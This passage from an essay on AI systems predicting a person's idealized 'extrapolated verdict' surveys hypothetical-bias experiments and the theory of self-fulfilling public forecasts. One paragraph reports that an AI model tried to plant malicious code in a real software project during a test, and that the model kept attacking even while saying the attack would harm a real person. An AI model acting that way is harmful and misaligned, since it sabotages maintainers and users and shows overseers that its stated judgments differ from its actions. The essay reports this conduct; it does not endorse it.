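Baker doubts that an ideal agent can properly ignore its own verdict. It makes sense to ignore information that is irrelevant or likely to mislead, as when a teacher grading papers ignores her students' taste in music. But a theory that defines the right answer as whatever a fully informed agent would choose gives no independent way to tell which information is misleading. In Baker's analogy, an archer can sensibly aim into the wind to hit a target, but not if the target is defined as wherever the arrow would land if she shot perfectly straight. Designers can avoid this objection because they aren't defining Fred's reasons. They can say that a forecast of his decision is no evidence about how his mother would fare in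 the home.

A more practical difficulty is that Fred may work out the verdict for himself. The verdict follows from his character, his beliefs and the state of his brain, so an almost omniscient Fred could be ignorant of it only if he lacked many of those facts or failed to draw an obvious conclusion from them. Some of the facts also matter to the decision. If Fred has always kept his promises to his mother, he can use that fact both to predict what he will do and to judge how much she relies on his word. Baker argues that making him an adviser doesn't help, because an adviser who knew everything about the actual Fred would know what Fred would decide if he were idealized.

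There are also questions that nobody can answer without knowing their own future verdicts. Baker imagines an invasion by demons that only a potion can defeat. The potion makes whoever drinks it ideal, but an adviser who doesn't know what she would do when ideal can't say whether drinking it would help. In a more ordinary case, Fred asks whether the AI should run his mother's affairs from now on by following his idealized verdicts. The idealized Fred can't answer well if the designers have hidden those verdicts from him.

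### Giving it only a probability

Designers could instead tell the idealized Fred that there is, say, a 70% chance that he will move his mother. Fred is then not certain of his verdict, so Baker's proof doesn't apply, and Fred can still deliberate if Rabinowicz is right. Baker doubts that he can, because he thinks being certain of a 70% chance might interfere with deliberation as being certain of the outcome does.

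The probability may also change as Fred thinks about it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent treats the probabilities of her own acts as evidence about the world. She uses them to work out which act has the higher expected utility, and shifts towards it at a rate proportional to its advantage. This changes her probabilities, so she has to recalculate. In the title's example, a man expects Death to be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Rabinowicz explains that leaning towards either option in such a case makes the other look better.

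Something similar could happen to Fred. Suppose that the more likely he thinks he is to move his mother, the more he suspects that he would be doing it for the sake of his own sleep. If p is now the probability that he will move her, let the advantage of moving her be 4 − 10p. At 70% the advantage is −3, so he leans towards keeping her at home and the probability falls. At 20% it is +2, and the probability rises. He settles at 40%, where neither option looks better to him, so he stays undecided and the designers don't get the verdict they wanted. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* takes from Huttegger the further objection that Skyrms's model brings in traits that a person's preferences don't capture, such as a tendency to rush or procrastinate. If Fred's year runs out before he settles, his answer might depend on how quickly he changes his mind.

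### Asking again afterwards

The designers could also let the idealized Fred decide first, then tell him everything they held back, including the AI's forecast and the facts about himself that would have revealed it, and ask whether he still agrees. This requires a second extrapolation, but it corrects many of the problems caused by withholding information.

Baker considers a more extreme version, in which an agent plans every choice in her life and becomes omniscient only afterwards. He objects that she made her choices in ignorance, and that her omniscience now prevents her from changing them. To avoid this problem, the designers should tell Fred what he decided before but not what he will say this time. His earlier decision is then a fact about the past, and he can reject it just as people can reject decisions they made last week.

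If he rejects it, the designers have a better-informed verdict, but they can't assume that he would stand by it if they asked a third time. If he agrees, he may be reluctant to contradict himself. The designers could check by predicting the answers of two more copies of Fred, both with all the facts but no memory of the earlier decision. They would tell one that he had chosen the care home and the other that he had chosen to keep his mother in her house. If both copies agreed with what they were told, Fred's agreement would be evidence of loyalty to his own decisions, not of what is best for his mother.

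## How far answers change when people know they will be acted on

We can't observe how much an idealized Fred's verdict would shift if he learned that an AI would carry it out, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary people. Researchers ask some people what they would do in a situation, after telling them that their answer will have no consequences, and put others in that situation for real.

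### What people say they would pay

Much of this evidence comes from economists trying to value things that nobody sells. A town considering a flood barrier, for example, might ask residents how much they would pay for one. People tend to name a larger sum in such surveys than they pay when the money is real, a difference economists call hypothetical bias.

People tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies that had each used the same method to obtain the hypothetical and real values. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, though some ratios were far higher. At the median, people who would really pay $20 say $27. This gap was smaller than the factor of two or three that was usually assumed, but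 a larger meta-analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, used 462 observations from 87 studies and found a factor of two.

The two results may not conflict, because a few extreme ratios can raise an average a lot without moving the median. If five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 6, the median is 1.35 and the average is 2.23. But with a spread like that, an AI couldn't estimate a real answer by dividing the hypothetical one by a standard number. Dividing by two, for example, would be too much for four of these studies and far too little for the fifth.

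### Believing that the answer counts

Many surveys fall between purely hypothetical and binding. Residents who answer the flood survey, for example, may suspect the council will read the results. Economists call a question consequential if the respondent believes the answer may affect what is done and cares about the outcome. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, worked out how a rational person would answer different kinds of survey question. A rational respondent will use the answer to a consequential question to influence what is done. If a question has no consequences, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory can't predict which one they will give.

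In theory, even a tiny chance of influencing the decision should affect how people answer. Suppose the flood barrier would cost each household $30 in tax and is worth $20 to Fred, and let p be the probability that his vote decides whether the town builds it. His expected gain from voting yes is p × (20 − 30) = −10p dollars. This is a loss whenever p is above zero, so he should vote no whether p is 90% or 1%. If p is zero, he has no reason to prefer either answer. Economists have called this a knife edge, because behaviour should change abruptly between no chance and a very small one.

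In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested the theory in a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they voted for it. The votes fitted the theory. The researchers concluded that many earlier experiments on hypothetical bias, which had used questions without consequences, may be weak evidence about surveys that people expect to matter.

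Other experiments suggest that a small chance of real consequences isn't enough to make people's answers accurate. In *Does Realism Matter in Contingent Valuation Surveys?*, Cummings and Taylor (1998) found that the connection between the survey and an actual payment had to be "rather powerful" before answers became accurate. *Truth in Consequentiality* describes a field experiment whose versions ranged from financially binding decisions to decisions with no direct financial consequences. Its results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a binding payment if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

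One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that people also get something from the answer itself. Suppose Fred enjoys voting for the flood barrier, and that this pleasure is worth $2 to him whatever happens afterwards. Voting yes now gains him 2 − 10p dollars, so he will vote yes if p is below 20% and no if it is above. The more he enjoys voting yes, the higher p has to be before he answers as he would if the decision were certainly his.

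This matters to designers who don't want to lie to the idealized self but would rather not burden it with a decision. They might tell it that there is a 1% chance the AI will act on its answer. If the knife-edge theory is right, the idealized self will answer as though the AI were certain to act, and the designers will have gained nothing. If Cummings and Taylor's result applies here, its answer will be closer to the one it would have given to a hypothetical question.

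Economists usually treat the real payment as the correct figure, but it can also be misleading. When a charity asks what people would donate, a high answer may encourage it to start collecting, and once it does, the same people can hold back and hope that others will pay. The survey then overstates what the project is worth to them, and the donations understate it. Hypothetical bias can also make a survey understate support. When economists compared a survey with a binding public referendum, this happened unless they accounted for whether respondents thought the survey would have any effect.

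### Money against another person's pain

Fred's decision about his mother is closer to a moral choice than to a purchase. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had people choose between making money and sparing a stranger pain. Each participant received £20. In each of 20 rounds, the stranger was due to receive a painful electric shock, and the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, or the full £1 to stop it. At the end, a random draw would multiply any money left over by up to ten, so a participant who spent nothing could leave with as much as £200.

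To make the situation convincing, the researchers had participants meet the other person, who was secretly working with the research team, and feel a mild shock themselves. Participants then watched what they believed was live video of the other person's hand. The footage showed real shocks but had been recorded earlier. A separate group only read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

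The 26 people who imagined the situation said they would keep an average of £1.53, but the 20 who faced it kept an average of £12.52. Only 7% of the first group said they would keep any of the money, while everyone in the second group kept some. The researchers also described both versions to 88 other people, and 74% of them predicted that participants would cause less harm when the shocks were real. Designers who rely on intuition to guess which way enactment will shift a verdict could easily make the same mistake.

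A follow-up experiment suggests that most of this gap had little to do with whether the choice was real. FeldmanHall and colleagues made the hypothetical version more detailed in three steps. The first group read a longer description. The second worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. The third also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and the third group's average did not differ significantly from that of people who faced the real choice.

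If that is right, people given the short description answered differently mainly because they couldn't picture the situation well, and much less because they knew it was imaginary. But only 15 people did the most realistic imaginary version, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. The question also changed form. People given the short description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, whereas people doing the full task could compromise. Someone who spends 40p a round can feel that he has helped and still go home with £12. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because the longer written description alone raised the amount people said they would keep.

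The follow-up is encouraging for an AI predicting Fred's verdict. It suggests that if the idealized Fred knows in detail what his mother's days in the care home would be like, he may give much the same answer whether or not he believes the AI will act on it.

### Five mice or one

In FeldmanHall's experiment, the selfish choice was also the harmful one. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a choice between two harms where the participant gained nothing either way. They based it on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

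Students came into a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Of the 192 who faced this choice, 16% left the five mice to be shocked. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation, and 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked.

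Students were more willing to act when they believed they might really hurt an animal, so concern about responsibility either did not make them more hesitant or was outweighed by something else. The setup probably favored action, since doing nothing meant certain pain for five mice. Fred, by contrast, is not certain what will happen if his mother stays at home.

Many of the students also doubted that a shock would come. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that it would not, they answered 55% on average. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because they gave it after the countdown had ended without a shock. A typical student seems to have thought there was about an even chance that the danger was real, and that was enough for the group to behave differently from students who knew it was imaginary. They also felt very uncomfortable, rating their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average.

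Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems, and worried that deceiving participants makes them suspicious. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that their results stayed the same when they left out the most skeptical students. They also argued that the earlier experiments tested something milder. In one, participants decided how to distribute extra meals for children. Nobody would have donated the meals without the experiment, so the children were better off whatever the participants chose.

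### Predicting one person

An AI that enacts Fred's verdict needs to know what Fred would choose, and averages can hide most of the changes in individuals' answers. Xhakollari et al. (2025) use a definition of hypothetical bias that covers deviations between hypothetical and real choices in either aggregate or more fine-grained measures.

Bostyn et al. gave the hypothetical and real versions of the mouse experiment to different students, so their results can't show how many people would answer differently in the two versions. If 100 students had faced both, and 34 had refused to press the button in the hypothetical version and 16 in the real one, at least 18 would have changed their answer. But the percentages would be the same if all 34 who refused at first had gone on to press the button and 16 others had refused in their place, in which case 50 would have changed.

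Before seeing the mice, the students read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did when the mice were in front of them. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting real behaviour.

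That conclusion was too strong. Evans and Brandt pointed out in a commentary that a link can be statistically significant in one group but not in another and still be about equally strong in both. When they tested the difference in strength directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this and said their experiment had been far too small for such a test. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings differently and found a weak link with what the students did to the real mice, though Bostyn and Roets disputed the method.

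Bostyn and his colleagues later ran a larger experiment with human victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and redirecting it to a third person. This time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to traditional imaginary dilemmas did predict their choices, moderately according to the abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

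When participants then faced the same choice again, about a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. This matters for any AI that enacts more than one verdict for the same people. Even a perfect record of what Fred chose when his choice was real might not predict his next choice, because the first choice gives him new reasons. If he has already asked his sister to take their mother for a month, he may think it is now his turn.

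Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had responded to imaginary trolley problems four or five years earlier, and showed them trolley tracks with bags of money on them instead of people. Each bag was another participant's $1 bonus, which would be lost if the trolley hit it. Those who had always minimized deaths in the imaginary problems were more likely to minimize the number of lost bonuses. Those who had let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be lost that way. The evidence of consistency was weaker for people who had intervened and caused more deaths.

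The answers still had some predictive value after four years, which is impressive. But the stake was only a dollar, and most of the choices would never take effect, because Dickinson randomly selected one of 15 scenarios to count and then one person from each group to decide. His participants were closer to voters in a large referendum than to someone whose mother will leave her house tomorrow.

### AI stand-ins for people

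A language model that has read Fred's letters and interviewed him for several hours could answer questions on his behalf, and designers could vary what they tell it about whether its answers will be acted on as often as they liked. But most of what people tell an interviewer about their choices is hypothetical, so a simulation that matched every survey answer Fred ever gave might still be wrong about what he would actually do by as much as those answers are. If he says he would keep £1.53 but actually keeps £12.52, a simulation that reproduces his answer will also be about £11 too low.

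Testing whether simulations capture the effect of knowing that an answer will be acted on would require choices that researchers actually carry out. They could interview several hundred people, build a simulation of each, and offer each person a real choice, such as $50 for themselves or $100 for a neighbor in difficulty. They would then compare each person's choice with two predictions from the simulation, one made after it is told the choice is hypothetical and one after it is told the choice is real. If the second prediction is no more accurate than the first, the simulations don't capture the effect, however well they imitate people's opinions.

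A model's actions may also differ from its answers. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by the UK AI Security Institute that October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, the model said more often, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall.

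Mythos 5 was not imitating anybody, so the result is not evidence about how people behave, but it does give designers a reason not to rely only on an interview with a simulated Fred. They should also put the simulation in a situation where it has to decide whether to sign the care home's papers, and see whether it does what it said it would.

### From ordinary people to an idealized self

The experiments make it likely that enactment will change some verdicts substantially, but they don't support a general rule about the direction of change. People are usually less generous with their own money than they say they will be. For payments, a reasonable first guess is that the hypothetical figure is between a third higher than the real one and double it. When the choice is between two harms to others, the mouse experiment suggests that people are more willing to intervene if the choice is real,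 with a difference of 18 percentage points. An AI that assumed everyone becomes more cautious when an answer counts would have predicted the wrong direction in that experiment.

How much of this applies to an idealized self depends on what causes the gap between hypothetical and real answers. If people answer hypothetical questions badly because they can't imagine the situation, idealization should remove most of the problem. The idealized Fred has visited the home, talked to the staff and spent a year thinking about his mother's evenings there, so his hypothetical answer should be close to his real one.

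The conclusion is different if temptation explains the change. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that real money overrode people's reluctance to cause pain. Some of those who went home with £12 might wish on reflection that they had kept less. If so, what they said beforehand was closer to their extrapolated verdict than what they did, and an AI that treated the real choice as the correct one would be acting on a lapse. The same could be true of Fred if, on the morning the car arrives, he sends his mother away mainly because he wants a night's sleep.

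Idealizing respondents could make strategic answers more common. An ordinary respondent may not notice that exaggerating would help, or may not bother to work out by how much. An idealized self with a year to think and a good model of everyone else's answers would notice, so a small distortion among ordinary people might become a large one.

The closest thing to direct evidence about better thinkers comes from Dickinson, who also gave his participants a cognitive reflection test, which measures how far people stop to check an answer that comes to them quickly. High scorers were less likely than others to choose the smaller number of deaths every time in the imaginary trolley problems, but more likely than others to choose the smaller number of losses every time when real bonuses were at stake. The tasks also differed in that one was about lives and the other about dollars. But if reflection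 can push people one way when they imagine a choice and the other way when they make it, the shift in ordinary people is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of the shift in someone who has reflected for a year.

The idealized Fred's position also differs from that of the participants in these experiments. They made decisions as themselves, usually about small sums or brief pain, and could explain their decisions afterwards. The idealized Fred would be deciding for a Fred who hasn't had the same year of thought, about a move that nobody can undo, and an AI would carry out his decision.

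## Proving that a correct announcement can exist

An AI that knew exactly how enactment shifts a verdict would still face the announcement loop, because people would react to a corrected announcement too. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, in their 1954 replies to pessimists like Morgenstern, looked for a forecast that would still be right after everyone had reacted to it, rather than correcting one repeatedly. They proved that under certain conditions such a forecast must exist.

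### A price forecast that comes true

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of an ordinary commodity. In their model, as Palacio-Vera describes it, the published forecast affects the price that suppliers expect, which in turn affects the market price.

Suppose potato farmers decide in spring how much to plant, before they know what a sack will fetch in autumn. If they expect a price of e dollars, they grow 20 + 0.5e thousand sacks. At a price of p dollars, buyers want 120 − p thousand. The price settles where the two amounts are equal:

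120 − p = 20 + 0.5e, so p = 100 − 0.5e.

The higher the price farmers expect, the more they plant, and the less each sack is worth when they come to sell it.

Suppose that without a forecast, the farmers would expect last year's price of $80 and grow 60,000 sacks, which would sell at $60. A forecaster who knows this can predict $60, keep the prediction secret and be right. But if he publishes it and the farmers believe him, they grow only 50,000 sacks and the price rises to $70. Publishing $70 would also fail, because the price would then be $65.

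If the farmers believe whatever he publishes, e equals his forecast P, and the response function is R(P) = 100 − 0.5P. He needs a P that equals R(P), and solving P = 100 − 0.5P gives 66.67. Farmers who expect $66.67 grow about 53,300 sacks, and buyers want that many at that price.

The forecast is correct, but buyers pay $6.67 more per sack than they would have without it.

### A majority that the forecast can reverse

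Simon made the same argument about election forecasts. Some voters may move towards the side that is ahead in the forecast (a bandwagon response), and others towards the side that is behind (an underdog response).

Suppose an AI extrapolates how many of a town's residents would, on reflection, approve of merging its two schools. If it keeps the prediction private, the answer is 52%. The residents have an underdog response, so for every percentage point by which the announced approval exceeds an even split, real approval falls by one and a half points:

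R(P) = 0.52 − 1.5(P − 0.5).

If the AI announces its private prediction of 0.52, approval falls to 0.49, which is no longer a majority. If the AI then merged the schools, it would be doing something that most residents, after hearing the announcement, would reject on reflection. If it announces 0.508 instead, approval is also 0.508, so the announcement is correct and a majority still approves.

The formula gives impossible answers at the extremes, such as 127% approval when the AI announces 0%. Approval therefore has to stay at 100% for announcements below 18%, and at zero for those above about 85%. A slope of −1.5 also exaggerates how strongly voters usually react. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) cites a review of election research that found no evidence of large net effects from polls, though it couldn't rule out small ones.

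With a mild bandwagon response, such as R(P) = 0.52 + 0.5(P − 0.5), announcing 0.52 raises approval to 0.53, and the correct announcement is 0.54. Compared with the private prediction, the correct announcement in these examples is closer to an even split under the underdog response and further from one under the bandwagon response.

A strong bandwagon response can allow several correct announcements. If R(P) = 0.52 + 1.5(P − 0.5), limited to values between 0 and 1, the correct announcements are 0, 0.46 and 1. The merger loses under the first two, although a majority would have approved if the AI had said nothing. A continuous underdog response allows only one correct announcement, because real approval falls as announced approval rises, and the two can be equal only once. Where there are several correct announcements, the proof that one exists gives the AI no reason to prefer any of them.

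### Why there must be one

The general proof needs no formula for R. Let P be any share from 0 to 1, and suppose R is continuous, meaning that the response never jumps when the announcement changes slightly. The gap g(P) = R(P) − P is the amount by which the resulting verdict exceeds the announced one.

The gap R(P) − P can't be negative when the AI announces 0 or positive when it announces 1, because a share can't be less than 0 or more than 1. The gap also doesn't jump as P moves from 0 to 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero for some P in that range, where R(P) = P.

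Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version that anyone can try with a pencil. Suppose you draw a square and its diagonal from bottom left to top right, then draw a line from any point on the left edge to any point on the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line must touch the diagonal, which marks the announcements that come true.

The proof works for bandwagon responses, underdog responses and any continuous mixture of the two. It also doesn't require that repeated corrections converge. In the schools example, the corrections swing further and further from 0.508, even though 0.508 is a correct announcement.

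A town dividing a fund among flood defences, a school roof and a clinic needs more than this, because the AI has to announce several numbers at once. The AI could adjust the announced share for flood defences until it came true, but this might change how much residents wanted for the roof. Adjusting the roof figure might then make the flood-defence figure wrong again.

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved a theorem that covers such cases. It applies to any region that is bounded, includes its own edges and is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any continuous function from such a region to itself maps at least one point to itself. The possible ways of dividing the fund form a filled triangle, which meets all three conditions, so if residents respond continuously, some announced division reproduces itself. The theorem doesn't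 cover regions with holes. A quarter turn of a ring, for example, moves every point on it.

Suppose the AI announces F% for flood defences and S% for the roof, with the rest going to the clinic. On reflection, residents then want (59 − S/2)% for flood defences and (10 + F/4)% for the roof. Announcing 60%, 20% and 20% would lead them to want 49%, 25% and 26%, but announcing 48%, 22% and 30% would lead them to want the same split that was announced.

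### Aubert's quarrel with Simon

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert attacked Simon's argument in 1982. According to MacTutor's *Karl Egil Aubert*, a biography in an online archive of the history of mathematics, one of his complaints was that Simon had used Brouwer's theorem where the intermediate value theorem would do. He was right, since an election share is a single number, but the simpler proof reaches the same conclusion. Aubert objected to such choices more generally, and in the introduction to a 1984 paper, reprinted in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he observed that in many academic circles nothing impresses or silences a colleague better than a deep theorem.

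Aubert's other objections were more serious. He held that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, and voters do come in whole numbers, so a share of the vote can change only in steps. He also denied that mathematics alone can establish a fact, even that something is possible. And he thought the proof was unnecessary, because experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true.

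Simon replied, and Aubert answered him in 1983. By Aubert's account, Simon believed that if empirical premises are stated mathematically, whatever follows from them mathematically must be empirically valid. Aubert thought this was a mistake, and especially bad here because the continuity of voters' reactions was "empirically meaningless". Simon was still writing about the problem fifteen years after Aubert's first attack, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

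If that was Simon's view, it is right as long as the premises are true, because a valid deduction from true premises can't have a false conclusion. Aubert's better point is that no observation could show whether the reactions of 300 voters are continuous, since no vote count falls between 152 and 153.

The objection about possibility is weaker, because the 1954 arguments needed to prove so little. In the conclusion Rochberg quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani say they have refuted the idea that people's reactions necessarily falsify every public prediction. Refuting it takes only one consistent case in which a prediction stays correct after people react to it, and the potato market is one. Aubert is right that mathematics can't establish whether any real market behaves this way, but the refutation doesn't depend on that.

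His charge of redundancy doesn't apply to extrapolated verdicts. We know from past elections that election forecasts can come true, but nobody has ever observed an idealized self confirming a prediction. An argument in principle is therefore worth more here than it was to Simon.

The cosmologist John Barrow revived the complaint about whole numbers in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. He wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was answering Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed Barrow's book *Impossibility* and thought this objection missed the point.

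### Counting whole people

Barrow is right about the theorem, but in a large group an AI may still be able to make an announcement that is very close to correct, and the proof of this doesn't use continuity.

Suppose a town has n residents and the AI announces that k of them approve. Let A(k) be the number who approve after hearing this. A(0) can't be less than 0, and A(n) can't be more than n. So if no announcement is exactly right, announcing 0 is too low and announcing n is too high, and there must be neighboring announcements, k and k + 1, where the first is too low and the second is too high.

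Suppose that raising the announced number by one never changes the true number by more than J people. The errors of the two neighboring announcements then add up to at most J + 1, so the smaller error is at most (J + 1)/2. If J is 2, that limit is 1.5, and since the errors are whole numbers, one of the two announcements is wrong by at most one person.

In a town of 300 residents, the formula from the schools example becomes A(k) = 381 − 1.5k. If the AI announces 152, then 153 people approve. If it announces 153, the formula gives 151.5, which must be rounded to 151 or 152. No announcement is exactly right, but 152 is off by only one person, or a third of a percentage point, and a majority approves whichever of the two numbers the AI announces.

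This version answers Aubert's charge of meaninglessness because a claim about J is a claim about how many people change their minds, which researchers could in principle check.

Chance will probably cause more error than rounding. Suppose that each of 1,000 residents independently has a 50.8% chance of approving after the AI announces 508. The number who approve will average 508, but its standard deviation is about 16, and nearly a third of the time there will be no majority. An announcement can then be correct only on average, which is how *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) states the guarantee that the 1954 papers sought.

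Uncertainty can also remove the guarantee. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This result about markets may not hold for verdicts, but an AI extrapolating what a town would want would presumably use all the data it could get rather than a narrow class of it.

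The argument from counting is useless when there is only one person. If Fred is the whole town, an AI that is wrong by one person is completely wrong.

### The assumptions, applied to verdicts

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that social predictions normally satisfy their two mathematical conditions, a bounded range and continuity. They called these conditions sufficient but not necessary. A correct announcement may therefore exist without them, but the proof doesn't guarantee one.

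Approval shares and divisions of a fund have a bounded range, but some wishes don't. Suppose an AI tells Fred how many years he would, on reflection, want to live, and he always wants one more than it announces. Then R(P) = P + 1, and no announcement is correct. If the AI can offer at most 150 years, 150 becomes correct, but only because Fred can't ask for more. Other verdicts, like "Not before Fred has talked to her", can't be placed on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers who want to use the theorem have to ask for something they can measure, such as days of paid care per week.

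The number of days of care may also vary continuously. If the AI announces 4.1 days instead of 4, Fred's considered verdict will probably change only slightly. But a choice between keeping and selling a farm can't change slightly, and an announcement that crosses 50% might suddenly shift opinion across a whole town. Continuity is therefore the assumption most likely to fail.

The 1954 result also assumes that a correct private prediction is possible. Grunberg and Modigliani stated this assumption and concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events "turn out to be those of private prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count it among the main differences between the 1954 work and later research on machine learning, which does not make the assumption. It is reasonable for potatoes, since a forecaster can compare an unpublished prediction with the autumn price, but nobody can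 make that comparison for a verdict that Fred would reach after a year he never had.

Fred's conclusion may depend on whether he reads the doctor's report before or after his mother's letters. If it does, there is no single verdict to predict, and R has no definite value until the designers fix the order.

Palacio-Vera found an exception to the rule that a correct public prediction is possible only if a correct private one is. The exception occurs when everyone is a tracker, meaning they do what they expect others to do, and everyone fully believes the forecaster. Similarly, if Fred believes whatever the AI tells him about his deeper wishes, any verdict it announces will be correct.

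### Knowing that it exists and knowing what it is

The remaining assumption is that the forecaster knows R, including how far people will believe him. The proof that a correct announcement exists doesn't rely on this assumption, but working out the announcement from R does.

Suppose the potato farmers only half believe the forecaster, and so expect a price midway between their original $80 and the one he publishes. If he publishes $66.67, they expect $73.33, and the price turns out to be $63.33. The correct forecast is now $64, because farmers who hear it expect $72, which leads to a price of $64. This is true even if the forecaster doesn't know how much the farmers trust him. Palacio-Vera points out that each level of belief has its own correct forecast, so a forecaster may never find the correct one even though it exists.

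In his own model, a correct public prediction is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe him. This requires that the group include a significant share of hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and that people revise their expectations after each mistake. That might help with a forecast published every year, but Fred can't sell his farm several times while he revises his expectations.

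An AI announcing extrapolated verdicts needs to know how Fred's reaction could change during his year of thinking, as well as how much he trusts it today. He might resent the announcement for a week and accept it by the summer, or accept it at once and later wonder why he did. The AI has to privately predict his reactions to every announcement it considers, including those it will never make, so finding a correct public prediction requires many private ones.

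Perdomo notes that the 1954 papers left open how to find the correct prediction efficiently. Perdomo's method requires bounded outcomes but not continuity. It uses a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes to learn forecasts that are right on average, and it chooses them partly at random. The guaranteed error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

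A pollster can build such a record over many elections, and a potato forecaster can build one over many harvests. An AI that tells Fred his verdict can see what he does next, but it never sees what he would have concluded after the year of reflection.

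## Verdicts for which no announcement is correct

Suppose Fred has a daughter who could take over the farm but hasn't made up her mind. If the AI announces that he would sell the farm on reflection, she offers to come home and run it. With her there, he would keep it on reflection. If the AI announces that he would keep it, she takes a job in the city. With nobody to take over, he would sell it on reflection. R(sell) = keep and R(keep) = sell, so neither announcement is correct.

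The existence proof requires a response that changes gradually, which is impossible when the only verdicts are "keep" and "sell". Most yes-or-no verdicts can still be announced correctly. If Fred would end up selling the farm whatever he hears, "sell" is correct, and if he would end up keeping it whatever he hears, "keep" is correct. If he would come round to whichever verdict the AI announces, both are correct. A correct announcement is impossible only if each verdict, once announced, would lead him to the opposite one.

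Each verdict makes sense given what Fred's daughter has done, so Fred isn't confused. The AI could still predict his verdict privately, because if it stayed silent and she stayed undecided, he would reach one verdict or the other and the AI could know which. It could also announce that he would keep the farm if his daughter ran it and otherwise sell, which remains true whatever she does next.

The condition works because the reversal depends on something the AI can specify. If Fred would still want to prove the AI wrong after a year of reflection, his verdict depends on the announcement itself. The AI can then truthfully tell him only that he would reject whatever it announced.

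### A cut-off at one half

A town's level of approval can take many values, but the AI's decision rule can make it jump from one to another. Suppose the AI will merge the town's two schools if it announces approval above 50%. On reflection, 54% of residents approve if they expect no merger and 46% if they expect one, because some of them think a merger would be right but don't want to be responsible for it.

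If the AI announces 54%, residents expect the merger and approval falls to 46%. If it announces 46%, they expect no merger and approval rises to 54%. Every other figure has one of these two effects, so no announcement is correct. The AI comes closest by announcing 50%, which is four points too low because approval then rises to 54%.

A four-point error, which would be acceptable in a newspaper poll, here means that most residents object to whatever the AI does, much like the man with the banana.

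Cut-offs of this kind are common. Perdomo mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. Suppose a student gets help if her predicted chance of graduating is under 70%, and help would raise her chance from 65% to 80%. If the school predicts 65%, she gets help and her actual chance is 80%, but if it predicts 80%, she gets no help and her actual chance is 65%.

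A verdict can lack a correct announcement only if the resulting verdict jumps downward as the announced one rises. By the reasoning of the existence proof, the resulting verdict minus the announced one can avoid zero only by jumping from positive to negative. If expecting the merger instead raised approval from 46% to 54%, both figures would be correct announcements.

Whether a correct announcement exists also depends on the cut-off the designers choose. If the AI needed 55% approval to act, it could announce 54%, leave the schools alone and be right. Alternatively, the designers could have it ignore the announced figure and act only if a majority would approve while expecting the merger to happen. Only 46% would, so the AI would again announce 54%, explain why it wasn't acting, and be right. Most residents would still want a merger that the AI refuses to carry out, but support would fall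 below half if it agreed.

### Enactment by lottery

Designers who want to keep the cut-off near one half can blur it. Suppose the AI never merges the schools if it announces 45% or less, and always does if it announces 55% or more. In between it draws lots, and the chance of a merger rises evenly from 0 to 1. If it announces P, the chance is

q = (P − 0.45)/0.1 = 10P − 4.5.

Suppose also that approval falls evenly as the merger becomes more likely, from 0.54 when q is 0 to 0.46 when q is 1. Then, between 45% and 55%,

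R(P) = 0.54 − 0.08(10P − 4.5) = 0.9 − 0.8P.

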